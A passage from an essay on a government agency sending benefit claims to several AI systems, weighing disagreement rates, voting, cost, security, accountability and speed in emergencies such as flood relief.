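If the agency divides its claims between systems, identical claims can get different answers. Two independent systems that are each wrong 10% of the time would disagree on 18% of claims, so a claimant's income could depend on which system received her file. Sending every claim to three systems and taking a vote avoids this, but the agency pays to process each claim three times.

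More systems also give attackers more targets. If each of three models has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 14%. If the models vote on each claim, the other two may outvote the compromised one. If the agency instead divides its claims equally among the models, the attacker controls a third of them. Someone could also steal claimants' files from any extra supplier that receives them. Knight and Leveson note that even in hardware, adding backup components can make a system less reliable, because there are more parts to fail.

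Blame also becomes harder to assign. If two of three models wrongly vote to refuse the warehouse worker, their suppliers may blame the agency's data, and the agency may say it only followed the vote. The law could make one official responsible for the combined decision and require the agency to keep each model's answer. Investigators could then see whether the same supplier's model was wrong every time.

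In an emergency, several systems can be slower than one. Suppose a flood destroys thousands of homes and the government wants to pay the owners by the weekend. It would have to change and test three sets of instructions, and caseworkers would face a backlog of disagreements between the systems. This gives some support to Bostrom's argument about coordination, since a single decision-maker doesn't have to wait for others to agree.

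The government could decide in advance to make a small payment whenever any one system approves a claim, and check the claim later. If each of three independent systems approves 10% of ineligible claims, 27% of those claims would get at least one approval, so this would cost more in fraud. For flood relief that may be acceptable, because the government can recover some of the money. For a decision that nobody can undo, such as deporting someone to a country where she may be killed, the government should act only if every system and a responsible official agree, however long that takes.
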